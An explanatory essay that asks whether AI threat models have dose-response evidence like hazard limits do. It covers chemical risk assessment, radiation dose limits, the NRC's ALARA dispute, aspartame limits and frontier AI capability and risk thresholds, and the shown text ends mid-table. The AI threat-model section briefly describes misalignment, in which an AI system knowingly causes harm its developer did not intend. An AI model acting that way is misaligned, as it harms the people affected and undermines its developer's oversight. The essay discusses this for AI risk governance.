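# Do AI threat models have anything like the dose-response science behind hazard limits?

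## How hazard limits are derived and what an AI threat model is

A hazard limit is the maximum exposure to something harmful that an authority or expert body allows people or firms. Such limits cover the radiation a hospital worker may receive in a year, the sweetener in a soft drink and the solvent vapour in a factory's air. Regulators usually justify them with a dose-response curve, a measured relation between the amount of exposure and the frequency or severity of a defined harm. They set the limit where the curve, or some extrapolation from it, shows harm small enough to accept.

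Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published a different kind of limit. The companies name abilities, such as helping a terrorist acquire a biological weapon, and commit to adding safeguards when a system has one of them. An expert body that set an AI limit would have to defend it against companies that disagreed, so it matters whether anything like a dose-response curve links those abilities to deaths or losses.

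### Hazard, exposure and risk

In *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) defines a hazard as the potential of a situation or substance to harm health, and risk as the likelihood and severity of that harm. A hazard creates risk through exposure, meaning contact with it. A tiger in a zoo enclosure is as hazardous as one in the forest, but it poses little risk to visitors. Bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but eating no more than the recommended portion should cause no harm. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* makes the same distinction with a shark, which is always a hazard but poses a risk only to swimmers.

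These definitions are the ones used in health protection, and BfR notes that other disciplines use the words differently. Writers on AI often call a dangerous ability a "risk" when a toxicologist would call it a hazard.

### From a curve to a limit

Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to groups of 100 rats every day for most of their lives and then counts the rats with liver tumours. The numbers are invented.

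| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Rats with tumours, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 12 |
| 100 | 41 |
| 300 | 78 |

These points form a stretched S on a graph. The line is nearly flat at low doses, bends upward between 10 and 30, climbs steeply, and levels off as fewer healthy rats remain to be affected. The two tumours in the undosed group are the baseline, the harm that occurs without the hazard.

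To derive a limit, an assessor first picks a point of departure, which is the dose in the observed data where the calculation starts. *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the options. One is the highest dose at which the animals show no significant increase in harm over the undosed group, here 10 mg. Another uses the data from all the groups. For this option, the assessor chooses a response, usually between 1% and 10%, fits a curve to find the dose that produces it, and takes the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around that dose. In the table, ten extra tumours per 100 rats appear at about 30 mg, so the lower end might be 20 mg.

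The next step is extrapolation, which means inferring the effect at doses or in populations for which there are no direct data. It is needed because people usually receive far less of a chemical than laboratory rats do, and may respond to it differently. EPA uses one of two methods, depending on what biologists know about how the chemical causes harm.

If the evidence points to a threshold, a dose below which nothing harmful happens, the assessor divides the point of departure by safety factors, typically ten for the difference between animals and people and ten for differences among people:

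10 mg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg per kg per day

If the evidence points to no threshold, or for a carcinogen is simply insufficient, the assessor draws a straight line from the point of departure down to zero dose and zero added harm, an assumption that radiation protection also makes under the name of the linear no-threshold model. The slope of the line is the added risk per milligram:

0.10 ÷ 20 mg = 0.005 per mg per kg per day

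Dividing an acceptable risk by that slope gives a dose. An authority willing to accept one extra cancer per 1,000 people would allow 0.2 mg. An authority that accepts one in 100,000 would allow 0.002 mg. (Both figures leave out the adjustment for body size and metabolism between rats and people, for which several methods exist.)

So one experiment yields limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.002 mg, and testing more rats of the same kind would not settle which is right. Whoever sets the limit has to judge whether the biology fits a threshold or a straight line and, if it fits a straight line, choose between 0.2 and 0.002 by deciding how much cancer is tolerable.

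Testing more animals would not settle the biology either, at least not in affordable numbers. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) describes the largest animal study then on record, which used 24,000 animals and was designed only to measure the dose that causes a 1% increase in tumours. Regulators often worry about smaller risks, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fit the same animal data about equally well but diverge below the lowest tested dose, where the limit has to be set. Even the large study's results were open to dispute. Its bladder tumour data seemed to show a threshold until analysts replotted them on a finer scale and found tumours rising with dose all the way down. A measured curve therefore narrows the choice of limit considerably but does not determine it.

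### The 1983 split between science and policy

The US National Research Council wrote its 1983 report, known as the Red Book, after Congress asked for help with disputed decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos. The report separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the use of facts to define the health effects of exposure. It has four steps: establishing whether the substance causes the harm, estimating the dose-response relation, estimating how much exposure people actually get, and combining these into a statement of the risk and its uncertainties. Risk management is the choice of a rule after weighing that result against costs, engineering and politics. EPA still organises its health assessments this way.

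The committee asked agencies for a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities. It advised against putting them in separate organisations, partly because doing so would not address the main problem, a shortage of data.

The committee also did not believe that the assessment half was free of policy. For example, the science permits an agency either to count benign tumours along with malignant ones or to leave them out, because some benign tumours progress and some do not. Counting them often makes a chemical look more dangerous. The National Research Council listed 13 such choices within dose-response assessment alone. It recommended that agencies write inference guidelines, which choose among the defensible options beforehand and apply to every chemical unless unusual evidence justifies an exception. These guidelines are much of what makes a chemical limit defensible, because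 they let the agency show that it did not choose its assumptions to suit the case.

On the management side, regulators openly choose the numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected examples from other industries. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that authorities accept ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and no measurement could show which is right.

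### What an AI threat model is

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. An AI threat model describes who could use an AI system to cause harm, or how the system itself could cause harm, and the steps involved. Koessler and colleagues use the term as another name for a risk model, a map of the pathways from risk factors to harm. In one pathway from their paper, a terrorist group steals an AI model, then conceives of, develops and releases a biological weapon that kills people.

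*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates two situations that call for different threat models. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do harm. The modeller asks what the system can do, what sort of person might exploit it and what that person would do with its help, then describes realistically the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each, so that the developer knows which abilities to test for. In misalignment, the system is itself the adversary, because it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

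Some threat models cover only part of the route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, whose scenarios describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway". The developer tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" that part. If it would, the developer returns to threat modelling and looks for barriers that remain further along the route.

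A threat model can also consist entirely of words. It becomes quantitative only when somebody attaches a numerical estimate to each step, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes. Expected harm is then the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success.

The amount an AI system adds to such a figure depends partly on uplift, which is the difference AI access makes to what a person can achieve, compared with the same person using other tools. Suppose 10 in 100 novices can finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 can finish it with an AI model as well. The uplift is five percentage points, and the ten novices who could finish without the model correspond to the two undosed rats with tumours. A baseline for AI is harder to define than a control group of rats. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the comparison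 should be with a world that has no current AI systems, or with one where competitors' systems are already on sale. They also warn that if companies count the systems competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

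### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of the AI cases depend on a distinction first stated in the same paper, between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. An example would be a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A third kind, the compute threshold, is set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training; the EU AI Act has one at 10²⁵. Koessler and colleagues consider compute thresholds a very imperfect proxy for risk, but good for deciding which models deserve a closer look. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" although it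 defined them by what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds.

In the rat experiment, the one extra cancer in 100,000 is the risk threshold, and the 0.002 mg, which an inspector can check, corresponds to the capability threshold. The curve and its straight-line extension justify the claim that 0.002 mg keeps the risk below one in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues want AI limits to be set in the same order, by defining the acceptable risk, developing risk models, and then using those models, as the rat experiment used the curve, to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable.

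Companies had mostly not worked in that order by 2024. According to the paper, they asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse a model cannot get access to it. At the end of 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* still described company frameworks as setting thresholds for capabilities but not for risks.

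Risk thresholds put different dangers on one scale, such as expected deaths from cyber and biological attacks, whereas two capability thresholds set by feel may allow very different amounts of danger. But Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on. Past incidents offered little data, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which knew what their models could do, and governments, which held the intelligence on attackers. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

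They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the acceptable risk. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those four industries, while AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves. California has since passed SB 53, which, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), requires developers of the most advanced models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, though the developers still write those thresholds themselves.

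### The five questions

A limit can fail at any step between exposure and harm. An overall rating of "good evidence" or "poor evidence" doesn't show which step is weak, so we ask the same five questions about each case to find it.

1. What is the dose? A limit needs a quantity that different people can measure and get the same answer. Chemicals are less simple in this respect than they look, since the dose a rat swallows may differ from the dose that reaches its liver, and assessors usually know only the first.

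2. What is the harm? Each kind of harm has its own curve, so a chemical may have one relation to weight loss and another to death. Stopping at an intermediate event, such as the acquisition of a weapon, makes the likelihood easier to estimate. It also makes the acceptable level harder to choose, because most people have firmer views about deaths than about acquisitions.

3. What data link them? The National Research Council put well-conducted studies of exposed people first, with animal experiments as the usual substitute. Where both are missing, what remains is modelling and the judgement of specialists, and a challenger can always find another specialist.

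4. How is the link extrapolated? In the invented example, the acceptable risk of one in 100,000 gave a limit 50 times stricter than the threshold method did, from identical data. A body that cannot justify its method of extrapolation has not justified its limit, however good the experiment underneath.

5. Does the link stay stable over time? A curve measured in one decade is useful in the next only if the same dose still does the same damage.

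Toxicologists can mostly take the fifth for granted. Bodies differ, and circumstances can change the relation between dose and harm. The National Research Council points out, for example, that asbestos and cigarette smoke together cause far more cancer than the figures for each alone would predict. But bodies don't adapt to get around a limit, whereas attackers change their methods when a safeguard blocks them. Defenders also repair the weaknesses that attackers used last year, and developers replace AI models every few months. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the defences in place and current threats. If so, even a well-measured relation between an AI system's abilities and harm could go out of date without any change in those abilities.

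## Radiation: dose limits and the atomic bomb survivors

Radiation limits are the strongest example of hazard limits backed by a measured dose-response curve. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of exposed people for decades, so nobody has to extrapolate from studies of rats. But the first limits came before any of that research.

### The tolerance dose

X-rays burned many of the doctors and technicians who first worked with them. In the 1920s, before there was an agreed unit, doctors measured X-rays by how much it took to redden skin. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated that the staff of several well-run X-ray installations were receiving about a hundredth of that amount each month. The staff seemed healthy, so he proposed this as a "tolerance dose", which a person could take regularly without lasting injury.

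Reddening the skin takes about 600 roentgens, the unit physicists soon settled on, so a hundredth of that dose per month is 6 roentgens, or 0.2 a day. An international protection committee adopted 0.2 roentgens a day in 1934, and its American counterpart chose 0.1. In modern units, the American limit allowed roughly 250 to 300 millisieverts (mSv) a year, five or six times what a US nuclear worker may receive now.

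Doctors already knew that X-rays could cause skin cancer and that radium had killed factory workers who painted watch dials with it, but they didn't know how the size of a dose affected the chance of cancer twenty years later. Someone who was going to develop leukaemia in 1950 looked well in 1930. The tolerance dose could be measured and enforced, and it probably prevented a great many burns, but it was based on the relation between dose and burns rather than dose and cancer.

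### The survivors

Since 1950, researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki have followed about 120,000 people in the Life Span Study, most of them survivors of the atomic bombs and the rest residents who were away at the time. They estimated each survivor's dose from the physics of the bomb, the person's distance from the explosion and any walls or terrain in between, as described in interviews.

The gray (Gy) measures absorbed radiation energy, and one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts that figure for the type of radiation and the organs exposed. For whole-body exposure to gamma rays, the two are about equal. US rules still use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, so 1 millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem (mrem).

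Ozasa and colleagues (2012), in *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors*, analysed the 86,611 cohort members who had dose estimates, 58% of whom had died by the end of 2003. For someone exposed at age 30, the risk at age 70 of dying of a solid cancer (any cancer other than those of the blood) was 42% higher per gray than for an unexposed person (95% confidence interval: 32% to 53%). The risk rose in a straight line with dose, and the researchers' best estimate of the threshold was zero.

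About four in five of these survivors received less than 100 mGy. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body whose recommendations most countries follow, says that the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, any effect is small, and ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide it.

The survivors are also an unusual group to use for setting limits in a hospital or a power station. They received their doses in an instant. They had lived through the bombing and its aftermath, which killed weaker people, and conscription had already taken many healthy adults out of both cities.

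### The nuclear workers

Nuclear workers receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) pooled the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States for the International Nuclear Workers Study, or INWORKS. By the end of the follow-up, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. Among workers with any recorded exposure, the average total dose to the colon, which the researchers used to stand for the whole body, was 20.9 mGy.

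The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. That puts the rate at the average dose about 1% above baseline, which helps explain why the study needed 300,000 people. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only lower dose ranges.

| Total doses included | Increase in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
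| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

If anything, the curve is steeper at low doses than over the full range. In the lowest dose range, the interval is wide enough to include a protective effect, no effect, or a slope nearly eight times the overall one.

Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, says the low-dose finding applies below 100 mrem, but the correct figure is 100 mGy, or about 10,000 mrem. The error matters because 100 mrem is the yearly limit for the public, and no study has detected extra cancers from one year at that dose.

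INWORKS also has weaknesses. It has no smoking records, so Richardson and colleagues checked for the effect of smoking indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer barely changed the slope. They also found little sign of a link between dose and chronic lung disease, which would have appeared if workers with higher doses had smoked more. The slope varies much more with the date of hiring. The estimated increase is 20% per gray for workers hired before 1958, with an interval that includes zero, and 122% for those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, which may account for some of the gap. Plutonium workers at Mayak in the Soviet Union had far higher doses, but their slope was a quarter to a third of the INWORKS estimate, for reasons that remain unclear.

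Radiation therefore appears to raise the risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of a few. Still, male bomb survivors who were exposed between the ages of 20 and 60 show an increase of 32% per sievert, which is statistically compatible with the workers' 52%, even though the survivors received their dose in a flash in 1945 and the workers received theirs over decades of employment.

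### The straight line and the sums behind the limits

For doses below the range the studies cover, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk falls in a straight line to zero at zero dose. EPA makes the same assumption for carcinogens without a known threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the model for cancer in 1991 "as a policy matter", because nobody had produced convincing evidence of a threshold. Experiments do show a threshold for burns and other direct tissue damage, and the NRC sets limits for these below the threshold, with a margin.

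The biological argument for the line is that a single particle track can damage DNA, and the body's efficient defences sometimes miss the damage. The argument against it is that cells repair DNA and may adapt to low doses, so a small dose might do less than proportional harm, or none. The NRC accepts that these mechanisms complicate the relationship between dose and harm. It also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded a cancer threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 10 mSv.

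The usual slope for the general population is 5% per sievert, meaning that 1 Sv adds five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. That figure has already been halved, because the ICRP assumes radiation does less damage when it arrives slowly. The INWORKS workers received their doses slowly, but Richardson and colleagues found no sign of a reduced risk per unit of dose.

The US limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year above background. For someone exposed at the limit for 70 years:

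1 mSv × 70 = 70 mSv = 0.07 Sv

0.07 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.35 percentage points

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so exposure at the limit would raise a person's risk of dying of one from 20% to 20.35%. The 70 mSv total is within the range where INWORKS found an effect. If risk depends on total dose, the public limit requires less extrapolation than one would expect from its small yearly figure, although the INWORKS workers were adults and mostly men, and the public includes children.

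US workers may receive 50 mSv a year. Over a 45-year career:

50 mSv × 45 = 2,250 mSv = 2.25 Sv

2.25 Sv × 5% per Sv = 11.25 percentage points

Adults are somewhat less sensitive than children, and a slope of 4% for them gives 9 percentage points. Richardson gave Pappas a figure of 20%, which the standard slope does not produce. Applying the INWORKS slope to a 20% baseline comes close, at about 23 points.

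On any of these figures, the worker limit allows far more risk than the limits for other occupational carcinogens. According to Pappas, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends reducing exposures that add more than one cancer per 10,000. A career at the radiation limit would add roughly 110 deaths per 1,000. Keeping the risk to one death per 1,000 would limit a worker to 20 mSv over a career, or 0.44 mSv a year, which is less than the public limit. Meeting the one-per-10,000 level would lower the career total to 2 mSv, which the average American receives in about four months from natural and medical sources.

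However, hardly any workers come near the limit. The average dose in INWORKS was 20.9 mGy, which works out to about one extra death per 1,000 workers, though many of them had careers much shorter than 45 years. So most of the protection has come from whatever kept doses far below the limit.

The choice of 50 mSv also depended heavily on judgement. The NRC says it set the worker limit in 1991 to make the risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. At about the same time, the ICRP cut its recommendation to an average of 20 mSv a year, but the NRC declined to follow, citing its regulatory experience. Both bodies used the linear model but disagreed about how much risk a worker should bear, which is a question of risk management under the National Research Council's division.

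### Weinberg's mice

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that some questions of fact can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer them, however much money governments spend. He called these questions trans-scientific. His leading example was the effect of very low doses of radiation.

The calculation concerned mutations in mice, not cancer in people. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens doubles the natural mutation rate. Standard-setting bodies then accepted a yearly dose close to 150 mrem for the population. If the response is linear, 150 mrem should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Confirming an increase that small with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, and confirming it with 60% confidence would take 195 million.

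Studies of people would also need very large groups. Even if two groups were identical except that one lived at today's public limit, a study would need about 200,000 people in each, followed until they all died, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 20.35%. The required number grows with the inverse square of the dose, so at a quarter of the limit it is about 3.3 million per group. At that dose, a slight difference in smoking between the groups would outweigh the effect.

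Weinberg thought that measuring the effects of very low doses was impossible in practice, but studies have since improved. INWORKS detects an effect within the 0–50 mGy range, which would have seemed far-fetched in 1972. Below 20 mGy, Weinberg is still right. A good enough account of how radiation causes cancer might let scientists estimate the risk without counting cases, but biologists don't have one. Weinberg wanted scientists to tell the public plainly where their knowledge ended, because decisions beyond that point were political.

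### The dispute over "as low as reasonably achievable"

If no dose is entirely safe, a worker just under the limit still carries some risk. Regulators therefore also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In the United States, this rule has applied alongside the dose limits for about fifty years.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's claim that the model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and force nuclear plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels.

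The NRC had already considered some of these questions. In 2015 three petitioners asked it to abandon the linear model, on the theory that low doses are good for people, and to raise the dose limit for the public to match the one for workers. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for the theory.

In its answer to the president, released on 1 July 2026, the NRC rejected the scientific half of the complaint. It proposed to keep the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready to use in regulation. It also considered a simple pass-or-fail limit for cancer, with no precautions below it, but concluded that the evidence does not support one. The basic annual dose limits would stay at 1 mSv for the public and 50 mSv for workers, but operators could apply for a higher public limit in particular cases, and workers could exceed 50 mSv in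 a year if their multi-year total stayed within a limit.

The NRC would drop ALARA because, it says, the rule has no clear stopping point. It says operators cannot tell when they have done enough, inspectors may enforce the rule unevenly, and "reasonably achievable" has come to mean something closer to "achievable". Operators would instead take set precautions at set doses. They would train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor each worker expected to receive more than 5 mSv. They could decline any further measure that cost more than $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two). They would not have to consider reducing doses to the public below 0.25 mSv a year.

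The $5,200 figure depends on the linear model, because the NRC obtained it by multiplying the value people place on avoiding a death by the cancer risk per rem. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the figure amounts to about $10 million per death avoided. Operators would therefore still use the linear model at doses where the NRC doubts it, but they could stop reducing doses once the cost of doing so reached that figure.

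The proposal would also raise the level of radioactive emissions at which a plant has to report and consider corrective action, from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would add 0.09 percentage points to a person's cancer risk, compared with 0.04 at the current level. Seventy years at the new level totals 17.5 mSv, which is in the lowest INWORKS range, where the data cannot distinguish harm from no harm, so neither side can settle that part of the dispute by citing a study.

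In its press release, the NRC (2026) described the dose limits as "set well below levels associated with known health effects". That is fair for one year at the public limit, but a worker at the annual limit of 50 mSv would reach 100 mSv in two years, and INWORKS found extra cancer deaths in that range.

Some critics think the NRC is giving up protection for no scientific reason. Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in a press statement, reported by Zhang, that regulation should not follow the wishes of the executive branch and of companies that stand to profit. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 0.25 mSv and may not stay there without regulatory pressure. That seems the most serious objection, because much of the protection has come from keeping doses below the limits.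 The NRC replies that current operators already comply with the new rule and need not change anything, but that doesn't mean the designers of new plants will aim for doses as low.

Supporters of nuclear power, though, have complained about ALARA for years. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators "just drove doses as low as possible". According to TMIA's *DOE memo on ALARA*, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute says that ALARA often means holding doses to a twenty-fifth of what other regulations treat as safe. The petitioners whom the NRC turned down in 2021 went further and also wanted the worker limit doubled to 100 mSv a year. The NRC expects its own version to save the industry $9.53 million a year, which looks modest when a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

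The NRC took comments on the rule until 31 August 2026. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months, and that the Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for its own facilities. No final rule had appeared as of mid-November. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) is about a different rule, on using data from government test reactors.

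### The five questions for radiation

Radiation has the best-defined dose of any hazard in this comparison. The dose is the energy absorbed by the body, and two inspectors with good instruments will get the same reading. But the sievert adds weighting factors that experts have revised several times, and researchers reconstructed the doses of bomb survivors and early workers.

The dose limits mainly concern death from cancer, which researchers can count from death certificates. They may omit other harms. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* describes the link between radiation and circulatory disease as well established above 500 mGy, with mixed results at lower doses. Cataracts may turn out to have no threshold dose.

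Two very large studies of people, with different kinds of exposure, link radiation dose to harm, and their slopes agree within their margins of error. The size of the slope can be disputed, but it would be hard to argue that harm doesn't rise with dose.

**How is the link extrapolated?** Regulators assume that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls. A lifetime of exposure at the public limit adds up to a dose within the range researchers have studied. The smaller doses at issue in the ALARA dispute are below that range, and the NRC applies the straight line to them as a policy because it has no better one.

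The link between radiation dose and biological harm is stable over time, as far as anyone can tell, because a gray in 2026 damages DNA as it did in 1945. Estimates of the risk have changed, however. The ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at a little over 1% per sievert in 1977 and at 5% in 1990, after the survivors had grown older and physicists had recalculated the bomb doses. Following the same people for longer could correct the estimates only because the underlying link had not changed.

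## Food additives and workplace chemicals: limits from animal tests

Most chemicals lack human data like those from the bomb survivors or the nuclear workers' badges. A company that invents a sweetener wants to sell it without waiting forty years to see how it affects people, so toxicologists feed it to rats and use the results to work out how much a person may consume. Food regulators have set limits this way since the 1950s.

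### From rat feed to cans of drink

An acceptable daily intake is the amount of a food additive that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For contaminants, such as chemicals that leak from packaging, assessors call the equivalent amount a tolerable daily intake and calculate it in much the same way.

Assessors usually take the highest dose at which the animals showed no significant harm, known as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), and divide it by 100.

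The limit for the sweetener aspartame comes from the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the World Health Organization runs with the UN's food agency. JECFA relied on a study by Ishii and colleagues, who fed rats 0, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 mg of aspartame per kg of body weight every day for 104 weeks and found no increase in cancer. The NOAEL was therefore 4,000 mg:

4,000 mg ÷ 100 = 40 mg per kg per day

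40 mg × 70 kg = 2,800 mg per day for a 70 kg adult

A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, according to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), so this adult would reach the limit at 9 to 14 cans a day. JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023) estimates heavy consumers' daily intake at up to 12 mg per kg for adults and 20 mg per kg for children, so few people come close to the limit.

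The 4,000 mg was also the highest dose that Ishii and colleagues tried. If they had stopped at 2,000 mg, the same calculation would have given a limit of 20 mg. If they had gone up to 8,000 mg and still found no effect, it would have given 80 mg. Their experiment produced no dose-response curve because the rats showed no response at any dose. The limit is easy to defend because people consume so much less than the rats did, but nobody can use it to estimate what would happen to someone who drank 30 cans a day.

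### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed dividing doses from animal tests by 100 to set limits for people, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, call the number arbitrary. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) adopted the factor of 100 in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

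The factor of 100 was originally meant to cover three things: people might be more sensitive than rats, some people are more sensitive than others, and the many chemicals in food might make each other more harmful. By the early 1980s toxicologists were explaining it as a factor of ten for differences between species times a factor of ten for differences among people, which left nothing for mixtures. In 1981 an international committee on pesticides had decided that mixtures needed no special treatment, partly because the possible combinations were unlimited and there was very little data on them.

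Evidence for the two factors of ten came later. In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each factor into one part for how the body absorbs and gets rid of a chemical and another for how strongly its tissues react. Renwick based his estimate of how much people differ in the first part on one sweetener and six drugs, tested mostly in healthy adults. The limited data would have justified a full factor of ten for differences in how animals and people process a chemical alone. But Renwick chose parts that multiplied to 100, so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

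The factor is therefore a convention, though research has given it some support. Martin and colleagues argue that it represents an adequate margin, not the worst case that many assessors assume. Nobody has officially defined the "appreciable risk" that an acceptable daily intake is supposed to avoid. Experts generally seem to mean a risk of between one extra case in 100,000 people and one in a million, but Martin and colleagues conclude that no one can say whether the limits keep the risk that low.

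### The benchmark dose

A more awkward problem with the NOAEL is that a worse experiment tends to produce a looser limit. In the invented rat study, the NOAEL was 10 mg because the next dose, 30 mg, clearly raised the number of tumours. If the laboratory had saved money by using only 20 rats per group, it might have found two tumours at 30 mg and none in the undosed group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The NOAEL would then have been 30 mg, and the limit would have been three times as high.

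There can also be a real effect at the NOAEL that the study didn't detect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reports that the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for outcomes that an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour, and about 5% for outcomes measured on a scale, such as organ weight.

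EFSA now prefers to use the benchmark dose, which comes from a curve fitted to the results from all the groups of rats. The limit is calculated from the lower end of the benchmark dose's uncertainty range. With fewer rats, that range gets wider and its lower end usually falls, so a company that runs a small study normally gets a stricter limit.

For outcomes measured on a scale, More and colleagues recommend that assessors fit 16 statistical models and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, rather than pick one curve. The ratio of the upper end of the resulting range to the lower end shows how uncertain the estimate is.

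A benchmark dose is calculated by fitting a curve to a response. The Ishii study found no response to fit, so a benchmark dose could not have replaced its NOAEL. Assessors using the method must still judge which studies to believe and which changes in an animal count as harm, and in 2023 they disagreed about both.

### Two verdicts on aspartame

In June 2023 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". A few weeks later the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) left the daily intake limit at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight.

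Most of the contradiction comes from the difference between hazard and risk. IARC grades the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, and it gave aspartame the third highest of four grades. Estimating how likely cancer is at a given dose was JECFA's job. The two bodies also read the evidence slightly differently. IARC found limited evidence that aspartame causes a type of liver cancer in people, while JECFA called the evidence for any cancer "not convincing".

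The human studies contain some warning signs. In a European study with 101 cases of this liver cancer, the risk rose by 6% for each additional weekly serving of artificially sweetened soft drink. A French study of about 100,000 people compared aspartame consumers with people who consumed none. Cancer was 12% more common among lower consumers, who averaged 3 mg a day, and 15% more common among higher consumers, who averaged 47 mg. If aspartame were the cause, one would expect fifteen times the dose to make more difference. The association also weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers kept only the participants whose diets they had measured best.

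The animal evidence is harder to dismiss. Soffritti and colleagues ran several studies in which they kept rats and mice on aspartame until the animals died naturally, and they reported more cancers at higher doses. Among male mice, the share with liver cancer rose steadily:

| Daily dose (mg per kg) | Male mice with liver cancer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 250 | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 14.5% |
| 2,000 | 15.6% |
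| 4,000 | 18.1% |

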